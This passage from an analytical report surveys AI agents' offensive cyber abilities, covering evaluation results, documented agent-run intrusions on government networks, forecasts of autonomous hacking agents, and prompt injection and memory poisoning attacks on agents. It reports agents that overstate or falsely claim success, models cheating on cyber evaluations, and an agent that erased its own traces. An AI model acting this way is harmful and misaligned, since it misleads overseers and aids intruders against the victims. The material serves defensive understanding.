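Most of the early failures came from two of the controllers, where agents got a valid reading in only 24 of 120 runs, compared with 118 of 120 on the other two. Once an agent could read values, it nearly always changed a relevant one. Many of the remaining runs then failed because of the physical process. In the heating task, for example, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C, but a protective trip forced cooling once it passed 135°C. If any accepted change had counted as success, 141 runs would have succeeded instead of 75.

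GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only 9 of them. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so some of the gap between models may reflect differences in willingness rather than skill. They also started each run with the controller already within reach, and no plant operator was watching the readings.

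When agents could see more of the process's state, 64.0% of relevant changes led to the full harmful condition, compared with 44.2% when they could see less. Giving an agent read-only access to a plant's measurements may therefore supply part of the information required for an attack.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

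### An agent that can only send email

An agent whose only tool is sending email can still change real systems, even though all it does directly is add a message to someone's inbox. The message cannot reliably be recalled, and some systems act on incoming mail automatically, for instance by changing a booking when a customer writes from the right address. People act on email too. If Fennick's accounts clerk pays an invoice because the agent asked her to, the payment goes through under her permission. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an AISI test in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code.

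The agent can therefore change real systems, but its indirect reach depends on who believes it and what those people can do. Letting it read email as well would widen that reach considerably, because it could adjust its story to the replies and receive the password-reset links that other services send to the same address.

### An agent whose advice a person always accepts

Suppose another agent can only recommend actions to Fennick's duty manager, who has approved all 200 of its recommendations. The agent has no tool for carrying them out and no permission on any system, so formally the manager makes every change.

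The perfect record doesn't show whether the manager or the agent is deciding, because a careful manager would also approve 200 good recommendations. Fennick could find out by slipping in a few bad ones. If the manager rejects them, the operation is delegated, since a person still controls the key decisions. If the manager approves them too, the operation is effectively autonomous because the agent is choosing what happens, though waiting for approval still slows it down and it stops when the manager goes home.

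Booz Allen's rules required a human to approve any physical action in advance, so someone must have approved moving the robot arm. But the people in the laboratory wanted to find out whether the arm would move. A shift supervisor at a working plant would have different reasons for approving or refusing a request, and might have 30 others waiting.

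## Whether the combination lets an agent run a whole operation

Persistent memory and tool access each remove an obstacle for an attacker. Together they support an argument that a few people with agents could soon do what used to take a large team:

1. Skilled labour limits how many intrusions anyone can run.
2. A long operation depends on knowledge from its earlier stages, which persistent memory can hold.
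3. Tools turn an agent's decisions into effects on real systems.
4. Once one agent works, running more copies of it costs little.
5. Therefore, anyone with such agents can run more intrusions, run them faster and keep them going for longer.

The four premises are plausible, but the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the agent will choose well for dozens or hundreds of steps on a network it has never seen before. Memory and tools do not supply that judgement. An agent with a perfect record of Fennick's network and every permission on it could still fail to realise that the backup key opens the third machine. Most of the tests below are relevant to this unstated premise.

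### Skilled labour and cheap copies

A hacking operation may involve an amateur with a few days and $1,000 or, if it is a top priority for one of the most capable states, up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. Agents can do a good deal of the planning, reconnaissance and exploit preparation that take up most of a typical campaign.

Labour is not the only limit, though. A ransomware gang also has to negotiate with its victims and launder the payments, and an intelligence service needs people who can tell which of 40,000 stolen documents matter. If agents made break-ins ten times as common and nothing else changed, these other jobs would become the bottleneck and the overall gain would be well short of tenfold.

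Copies of an agent are cheap to run but not free. Operators pay for tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million of them for each attempt at its longest simulated intrusions. A developer can also close an account that is running a thousand suspicious copies. Operators can avoid account closures by using open-weight models, which are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

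A new copy of an agent has the original's skill but no information about its own target. If a thousand copies attack a thousand firms, each must find out where the valuable files are, what the staff call the project, and which logins look normal overnight. Copying therefore helps most against many similar victims and least against a single unusual one.

Copies of one model tend to share its faults. If the first agent misreads a login error, the next 50 may well misread it too. A defender who has learned to recognise one copy will also find the others easier to recognise.

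### AISI's simulated intrusions

The best-known tests of whether an agent can link many steps come from AISI. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation.

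AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

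By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI noted that the stronger results came from a later version of the same model, so ability can jump without a new product. The models also got further when they could use more tokens, and AISI expected them to keep improving with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed.

These runs are good evidence for the unstated premise, because the later steps depended on the earlier ones and nobody guided the model between them. But the range is easy to attack. As in Cooling Tower, there are no active defenders and the model starts inside the network, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

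Mythos Preview faced no defenders in the April evaluation, so the result is not evidence that it failed against them. AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but as of 25 November its list of publications included no results from such a range.

Another limitation is that AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities in the range and arranged them into a chain, so a route to the goal exists. A real network may have no such route, and an agent has to decide when to stop looking. Results can also depend heavily on a few weak points, even when nobody planted them. In an Anthropic test on an imitation of Firefox with reduced security, Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of attempts. Without the two most exploitable bugs, which Mozilla has since patched, the rate was below 5%.

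Some successes may not have come from hacking skill. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A real attacker could use any route that worked, including one the testers never intended. But a model that passes by finding the answer in the test's files has used a shortcut that doesn't exist on Fennick's network.

### Newer models and harder targets

Mythos Preview did not stay ahead for long. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's later figures for expert tasks in its advanced suite: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's lead of under three points is too small to be meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics took the similar scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of its model. The scores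 are equally consistent with two companies having reached a dangerous level at about the same time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One of the three test suites, FrontierCyber, gives the model a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws, and the model has to find its own way in. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

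| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The multi-stage scenarios are the most relevant to a whole operation because the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, and its average success rate was more than twice Sol's. Its successful runs would also have cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token, which strengthens the premise that copies are cheap.

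FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are less informative than they appear because they are Irregular's predictions, and both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, which is still notable.

Astra also found several previously unknown flaws. One was in a widely used database system, and Astra's exploit let it run its own code on the server. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

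Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is compatible with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cybersecurity abilities, because only one of the two conditions for that level concerns end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the level, and it did so under the other condition, by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can find a new flaw in a well-protected database without completing an attack on a company that uses it.

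As far as public tests can show, the limit that AISI left untested in April therefore still held in September for the best-protected targets. There is less evidence about later models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. By 25 November, AISI had listed no cyber capability results for Mythos 5.2, which came out that month, or for GPT-6.2.

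### Where long runs break down

Success rates do not show why an agent fails, and the reason affects which premise the failure casts doubt on. For each set-up, Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the run in which each model made the most progress. Their findings therefore describe the agents near their best. In the harder scenario, no agent reached the last three tasks, even though an expert had divided the work into ten.

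The study's five AI judges also named the main faults in each run. When agents in the easier scenario followed the expert's plan, the most common fault was a badly constructed command, which appeared in 18 of 30 judgments. When they made their own plans, it was an unsupported assumption, in 25 of 30. Lohrasbi and colleagues describe agents assuming that one account's credentials would work for another. When the login failed, an agent might send the same credentials again through another program, so having tools did not correct its mistaken assumption.

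Memory could fail in the same way. In one fully autonomous run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected credentials it needed for the next stage but never used them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the reverse problem in the tests by Shao and colleagues. It often failed to find the value it was supposed to reuse, and in some of those runs it kept trying to log in to one service instead of looking at the others. It finished 205 of the 210 valid runs in which it found the value. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a task about uncertain results, where the model succeeded in all eight runs that reached the decision point and failed in the two that did not. A better memory would have helped this agent very little.

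Newer models probably no longer have some of these faults, since scores on AISI's range rose quickly after the models described here were released. But it is unclear from the higher scores which faults are gone, and an agent that reaches step 30 will face problems that earlier agents never got far enough to encounter.

### False reports and the cost of checking

Agents sometimes report successes that did not happen, as the judging model did in the Canadian tests. This is a minor problem for an operator with one agent, but an operator with a thousand would need staff to check their reports.

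In a hypothetical case, an operator sends agents against 1,000 companies. If 5% of the attempts succeed and the agents wrongly report success in a tenth of the others, the operator receives 50 true reports and 95 false ones. Checking all 145 at an hour each takes about three hours for every real intrusion. AISI estimated 20 hours of expert work for its 32-step intrusion. By that comparison, the operator still saves most of the labour, but gets only about seven times as much from each hour of skilled time, much less than one might expect from the number of agents.

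How hard it is to check an agent's work also depends on the goal. A ransomware gang hardly has to check, because victims will report that they have lost their files. Reading a stolen bid takes only a few minutes. Checking is much harder for an intelligence service that wants to stay in a network unnoticed for a year, because success produces no visible event, and contacting the hidden agent for a status update could expose it.

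### Detection

Agents on AISI's range face no penalty for being noisy. If a defender had a 2% chance of catching and removing the agent at each of the 32 steps, the agent would get through all of them undetected with probability 0.98^32, or about 52%. That would cut the newer Mythos Preview's success rate from 60% to about 31%. With a 5% chance at each step, the rate would fall to about 12%.

The real chance of detection varies from step to step, and no published result measures it for these models. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest, but they are short exercises, so a score of 52% does not mean an agent has a 52% chance of staying hidden throughout an operation. Still, evasion scores hardly changed between two models that differed greatly on every longer or harder task.

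Detection is a much bigger obstacle for agents that attack a chosen, well-defended target than for agents that attack many targets. A criminal who attacked 1,000 targets with a 12% success rate would still break into 120 of them. A spy who wanted one particular ministry's files would probably fail at that rate, and the failed attempt would warn the ministry.

Speed partly makes up for this. Intruders have taken an average of about 48 minutes to move from the first machine to the second, and a defender who responds within half an hour can often stop them. If an agent needs only five minutes, the same defender responds too late. But speed helps less in an operation that lasts for months, because defenders get new chances to catch it every day. The conclusion's claims that agents allow more intrusions and faster ones are therefore better supported than its claim that they allow longer ones.

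### Time horizons

Pass rates are a poor measure of how fast agents are improving, because a test becomes useless once models solve all of it. Many researchers therefore use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 27-hour horizon may take much less than 27 hours to finish such a task.

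METR, the research non-profit that developed the method, published new figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks largely involve software, which draws on many of the skills an intruder needs. Unlike an intruder, though, a programmer can usually rerun a failed test unnoticed and has no opponent trying to stop the program from working.

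AISI measures a separate horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had become too easy. Only six of the tasks last eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

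Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pace when it tested models on offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that models' time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours at 50% reliability.

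### When a HACCA might arrive

The March 2026 estimate that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030 comes from extending such trends to a time horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, at 50% reliability. In December 2025 the best horizon for software tasks was 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours from there takes about 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. For cyber tasks the horizon was 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025. That leaves 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives spring 2030.

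The rates measured since then bring the dates forward.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, same start, AISI's February 2026 rate | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Cyber, 3 h, early 2026, Lyptus's rate | 5.7 months | End of 2028 |
| Software, 27 h, November 2026, METR's rate | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |

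The last row is only roughly comparable with the first because METR changed its tasks in between. But all the later rates imply a one-month horizon before 2029, so the 2030 end of the original range now looks late.

It is much less certain whether a one-month horizon would be enough for a HACCA. A HACCA has to match roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in three months, which is 30 person-months of work. Reaching a 30-month horizon would take another 4.9 doublings. At METR's current rate, this would move the projected date from autumn 2027 to early 2029, and at the older rates it would move the whole range into the 2030s. But a team divides its work, so no single task within an operation needs to be close to 30 months long, and the required horizon is probably somewhere between one month and 30.

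GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% reliability but only 55 minutes at 80%. Succeeding half the time may be enough for finding a flaw, since an attacker can usually try again on a private copy of the software, but it is not enough for copying files out of a closely watched network, where one mistake can end the operation.

A HACCA needs all its skills at once, so its arrival depends on whichever skill develops most slowly. Time horizons hardly measure an agent's ability to stay hidden, coordinate many copies or adapt to an opponent who fights back. If evasion keeps improving as slowly as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, an agent could have a one-month time horizon years before it could stay undetected for a month in a well-defended network.

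## Intrusions carried out with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In the intrusions that researchers have documented so far, agents mostly found weak passwords, old software and badly configured services. The best-documented operation lasted four days, and none of the intruders needed an agent that could hide in a well-defended network for a month. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do against hardened targets, but better evidence of how people and agents divide the work on a real network.

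### The campaign of September 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic did not name the victims.

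Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to gathering data for removal. According to MSSP Alert's *Google*, people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt. Even if every attempt had reached all of them, the campaign would have needed only 120 to 180 human decisions. It still counts as a delegated operation, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* similarly describes it as autonomous operations "with human supervision".

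An agent that sends thousands of small requests will account for most of the steps in almost any operation, even if a person makes every important decision, so the percentage should not be read as the share of labour saved. Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings. The operators therefore faced the checking problem described earlier, which may be one reason people stayed involved.

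The account depends on Anthropic's records, because the group worked through Anthropic's service and no outsider could watch the sessions. The company had an interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective, though it also admitted that the model overstated its findings, which makes the model look less capable.

### Thailand's finance ministry

By July 2026, an agent was operating inside a government network without anyone approving its commands. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) describe three folders they found open to the internet on a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July. The 585 files in them included malware, stolen credentials, scripts written for the ministry's systems, and logs from Hermes, the open-source agent that keeps notes in two small files.

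The operators had turned on "YOLO mode", in which Hermes runs even dangerous commands without asking. Five logs of its work remain. The agent looked for ways to gain higher privileges on ministry machines, listed services and files, and searched a web folder of the permanent secretary's office that held personnel records going back to 2012. One log contains repeated errors because the agent produced more output than the server could process.

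People also did a good deal of the work. The logs indicate that the operator told the agent to search that folder. The scripts reflect detailed knowledge of the ministry's internal network. The operators had also prepared a custom program, Hades, to keep control of compromised machines.

The attack may have been autonomous only in its survey stage. Hunt.io and Diachenko describe it as "largely driven by Hermes", but five logs of survey work are weak evidence for that. The logs show an agent exploring a real network unattended, but not planning the intrusion. Turning off approval removes the pauses between steps, but a person can still choose what the agent does next.

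The researchers do not know how the operators first got in. They found no sign that data had left the network, but they saw only a few days of files from an operation that had begun by late June at the latest and was still running. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion. Several signs suggest that the operators speak Chinese, but Hunt.io has not linked them to a known group.

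### The operation against Taiwan

In August the Israeli security company Dream described a larger operation against an Asian government that it did not name. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Dream had recovered a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files produced by the attackers' system. The *Financial Times* identified the target as Taiwan. A day after Dream published, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026).

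The operator had combined Hermes with OpenClaw, the personal assistant that became popular early in the year, into a system that ran up to eight helper agents at once. Between 1 and 4 July it launched 12 waves of attacks. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied internal credentials and more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents got in through predictable passwords and services that should never have been public, and needed no previously unknown flaws.

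Accounts differ on how much further the agents got. Lagonsin writes that they "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying the system was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning a nuclear agency's public systems is very different from breaking into them, and Dream's own wording is safer to rely on.

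The headlines also described the attack as more autonomous than Dream did. Dream called it "near-autonomous". According to Kevin Surace, a technology executive quoted in *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) by Tenable, another security company, people selected the targets, defined the objectives, assembled the system and reportedly persuaded the underlying model that the work was an authorised security test.

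All of that could precede an autonomous operation, since somebody has to state the goal. But Taiwan's ministry described the attack as a hybrid of manual operations and help from agents. If people were also working by hand between 1 and 4 July, the operation was at most partly autonomous. Dream and the ministry could both be right, because Dream examined the agents' files, which might not record what a person typed on another machine.

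Two sources support the claim that agents took part in attacks on Taiwan's government. The figures of 21 systems and 85 accounts depend on Dream alone, which refused to share its data with Reuters. Tenable writes as if the ministry had confirmed them, but Blanchard and Satter quote no such numbers from its statement. Attribution also depends on Dream alone, which found signs of a Chinese-language operator but no link to a state. Tenable considers a contractor or patriotic hacker slightly more likely than the Chinese state.

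### What the recovered workspace shows about retained knowledge

An operation with 12 waves and up to eight agents produces far more text than one context window can hold, so the system had to store its results elsewhere. The archive records what the system stored, and every part of the memory cycle appears in it.

Some of the entries were about the target, such as which systems trusted one another and which accounts worked, and others were about methods. Between attacks, the system ran research sessions it called "Learning Cycles". It searched vulnerability databases, code repositories and published security research for techniques that suited this government's software, then used the results in the next wave. An operator could apply much of what it learned about methods to another government with similar systems.

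Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed, and they rejected seven. One supposed database flaw was actually a mail server timing out. The judging model in the Canadian experiments sometimes missed false successes. The seven rejections show that checking can catch false findings during a real attack, but nobody has reported how many passed the check.

The system also used its stored data to choose its next move. It scored each possible chain of steps by how many steps the agents had already confirmed and how likely the chain was to be blocked. Before its most successful move, from the compromised accounts into internal systems, it estimated a 99% chance of success. The move worked for 84 of the 85 accounts.

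The result is closer to one correct prediction than to 84, because every account went through the same central login system, which did not require a second proof of identity. Once one account had got through, nearly all the others were bound to get through too.

Some of the stored material was of little use. The agents found a public guide to the government's login system, downloaded two sample projects and reviewed the code, but according to Tenable the review led to no confirmed exploit. No one ran the same attack without memory, so the archive cannot show how many of the 85 accounts memory helped the system obtain. It does show that a system built from free software retained facts through 12 waves of the attack on a live government network. The same files also gave Dream a detailed history of the operation, a risk for any attacker who keeps such a memory.

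### Operators working alone

In several other cases from 2026, one person directed agents at many targets. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who ran 66 operations against governments and companies in 16 days and reached 48 systems. That is about four new operations a day, a pace one person could hardly sustain by hand.

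Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* that the security company CloudSEK found a server belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group with suspected links to Kazakhstan. The server held stolen government documents and records of a Hermes agent that helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of its own activity. The operator wrote to the agent in Russian through a messaging app, which made it possible to direct parts of an espionage operation from a phone.

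Operators who used agents sometimes did the damage themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked an individual who used Hermes with a DeepSeek model to scan automatically for vulnerable systems. The operator manually carried out the confirmed thefts, from three targets, and the takeover of 11 other systems.

The clearest example of an agent adapting comes from JADEPUFFER, a database extortion campaign. According to the security company Tenable, one of the campaign's agents failed to insert a credential, worked out that a piece of software was missing and sent a corrected series of commands, all within 31 seconds. Trend Micro, also a security company, identified two campaigns in Latin America in which agents carried out attacks from first entry to the removal of data. The two groups worked independently but used very similar tactics.

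### ARTEX

Dream stressed that the system used against Taiwan took a lot of work and required "careful adjustment to the specific task". ARTEX users can skip most of that work. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes a notice of 13 November in which the FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Both judgements can be true, because one skilled developer can make the adjustments and everyone else can download the result.

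The FBI found that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access means control of an account with administrator-like powers. It is usually the hardest thing for an intruder to get, though the intruder must still carry out the theft or sabotage. Greig reports that Canadian officials have dealt with incidents on the same timescale, in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems.

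These are the fast cases. Without an average, or a comparison with human intruders on the same networks, it is impossible to work out from the three-hour figure how much time ARTEX saves. That speed still matters to a company like Fennick, whose technician doesn't read the overnight alarms until nine in the morning.

The notice is also relevant to detection, a question that tests have left mostly open. ARTEX makes a large number of attempts and sets off alarms, but it works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up. Setting off alarms did not stop these attackers, at least where only a person could respond.

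Both criminals and states use ARTEX. Investigators have linked it to attacks on banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, and Microsoft found Chinese state-backed hackers using it in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Amazon described groups that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. This scheme obtained its own computing power, as a HACCA would have to, but people had set it up.

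By December the FBI was treating ARTEX as one example of a broader change. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The agents tend to combine several minor configuration errors, none of which looks urgent by itself, into a route to administrative control. The FBI recognises them partly by how quickly they make decisions, change a failed request and use a credential they have just found. A fast conventional program might look similar for a while, so some incidents will be hard to classify.

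Greig lists breaches disclosed by the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but a date in the autumn of 2026 does not prove that ARTEX was involved. The evidence is slightly stronger for a few of them. Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that US officials increasingly suspect China-linked hackers, probably with ARTEX, of breaching the Department of Agriculture, an FBI crime database and an unclassified platform that the CIA uses. The severity of these breaches is unclear, and the Chinese Embassy rejects the allegations.

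### Why dates and counts of ARTEX differ

Cisco Talos says ARTEX was published in July 2026, while Greig says it was released in August. The developer may have first put the code online in July and released a usable version, or attracted notice, a few weeks later. The developer has since removed the original project page, which makes this harder to check. The October date in the FBI's second notice refers to the wider series of campaigns, so it does not conflict with the FBI's earlier statement that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August.

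Counts of installations can vary for legitimate reasons. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. The real total is probably much higher, because a scan from outside misses copies behind firewalls. But as with PentAGI, the count includes testers' copies, and one operator may run several. A scan a month later might find fewer panels only because their owners had read about the first scan and hidden them.

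The figures for Hermes also require caution. Hunt.io's search for exposed Hermes control panels returned about 5,900 "events" in a month, but one panel can produce more than one event. Another search found 575 individual files of Hermes output in public folders, and the server used against Thailand alone held five such files. Hermes is also a popular general assistant, and most people who leave a panel exposed are presumably not using it for espionage.

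### Which operations outsiders get to see

Investigators can describe the agents' work in such detail mainly because several operators were careless.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| The 2025 Claude campaign | Anthropic detected it on its own service |
| Thailand's finance ministry | The operators left folders open on their server |
| Taiwan | Dream recovered the workspace, and the government's monitors noticed the attacks |
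| Silent Lynx | The group left a server exposed |
| VULONE's 66 operations | The operator left a server exposed |
| Unit 42's lone operator | The agent exposed its own working files |
| The credential theft completed in under six hours | Google's investigations and monitoring |

To some extent, the better operators are probably still hidden and their agents probably achieve more. A disciplined intelligence service would not leave 585 files in a public folder, and it might also choose stronger targets.

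However, the same selection can make agents look more independent than they usually are. In Unit 42's case, the agent started a file server in its home directory, which put the operator's files on the internet. A person approving each command might have stopped it. Suppose 20 of 100 operators leave their agents unsupervised and the other 80 approve every step. If a quarter of the unsupervised operations and one in forty of the supervised ones expose a server, researchers will find five unsupervised operations and two supervised ones, even though only a fifth of all the operations are unsupervised.

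Exposed workspaces also make the agent's share of the work look larger, because agents write down nearly everything, unlike people. A human operator may spend an hour deciding which ministry to attack and leave no file.

Hermes could seem prominent partly because servers running it are easier to find. It saves its output in a predictable place, so once researchers had found one exposed server, they could look for others like it. Tenable takes the similar methods of unrelated operators as evidence that free tools have lowered the barrier to entry. That conclusion is probably right, but operators who use private software, or who change where Hermes keeps its files, are much less likely to appear in the comparison.

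Investigations that begin with a victim are a useful check because they do not depend on the attacker leaking files. CyberInsider reports that Google's autumn findings drew on incident response by Mandiant, its investigations business, as well as on tracking of known groups and detections on Google's own services. Those findings include the credential theft in under six hours, so the evidence for fast operations run by agents does not come only from leaked servers. This evidence also misses intrusions that victims never notice, which are the kind a skilled spy would carry out.

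### A threshold, or old methods at a new speed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. According to its subtitle, agentic threat activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Two weeks later, CISA stressed that attackers were still using the same techniques and exploiting the same vulnerabilities, but at greater speed and scale.

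The documented cases support CISA's view on methods. The agents in Taiwan got in through flaws that security teams had been warning about for years, and the operators who attacked Thailand's finance ministry had collected exploits for flaws first disclosed in 2017 and 2021. Tenable compared several groups and reached the same conclusion, calling the use of agents "additive, not transformative".

In one possible exception, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers used Cairn, another kit on CISA's list, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. Greig describes this only as an allegation. If more such cases follow, it will no longer be true that agents attack the same vulnerabilities as before. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws, so more cases are likely.

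Google's term better describes who does the work. In the 2025 campaign, people stepped in several times for each target. By the following summer, one operator could start 66 operations in 16 days, and the system used against Taiwan could change its approach without waiting for instructions. Neither change requires a new technique, and both are consistent with CISA's view.

The number of victims would be the most direct evidence of greater scale, and it seems to be rising. Incident response firms told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. But these figures cover all breaches, and no one has separated out those that involved agents.

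Google's November findings also include exploits made from patches. A patch reveals the location of a flaw, because anyone can compare the corrected program with the old one. Skilled attackers have long done this, but the work took time, and companies used that time to install the patch. An agent that shortens the work from weeks to hours makes the same method more dangerous. For Fennick, whose technician was away for three weeks, it removes nearly all the time in which a late update could still have helped.

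## Attacks on the agents themselves

Several operators in these cases lost their agents' files because they left a server open. An owner can also lose control of an agent on a secure server, because an agent acts on what it reads, and strangers write much of that. Someone who wants the unpublished Fennick bid could break into the company's network or send a message to an agent that already has access to the file.

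### Injection, poisoning and borrowed permissions

Prompt injection works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. Xu and colleagues call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the model mistakes content for a command. If a complaint to Fennick contains a hidden instruction to forward the clerk's mail, an agent asked only to summarise the complaint may obey it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug. Training can make a model less likely to obey such instructions, but the text alone cannot prove who wrote it.

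In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's persistent memory. Attackers often do this through prompt injection, but the entry itself need not contain an instruction. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), users without special privileges can plant entries by sending the agent ordinary queries, and an entry may have no effect until a related task retrieves it.

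An attacker can also misuse a trusted agent's permissions by getting it to do something the attacker is not allowed to do. This may not require a hidden instruction or a false memory. A stranger could simply ask Fennick's agent for the bid, and the file server would receive a valid request from a valid account.

One attack can combine prompt injection, memory poisoning and social engineering, but each needs a different remedy. Ending the session removes an injected instruction, while a poisoned memory entry stays until someone deletes it. Neither step helps if the agent gives files to anyone with a plausible story.

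### A false fact at Fennick Ferries

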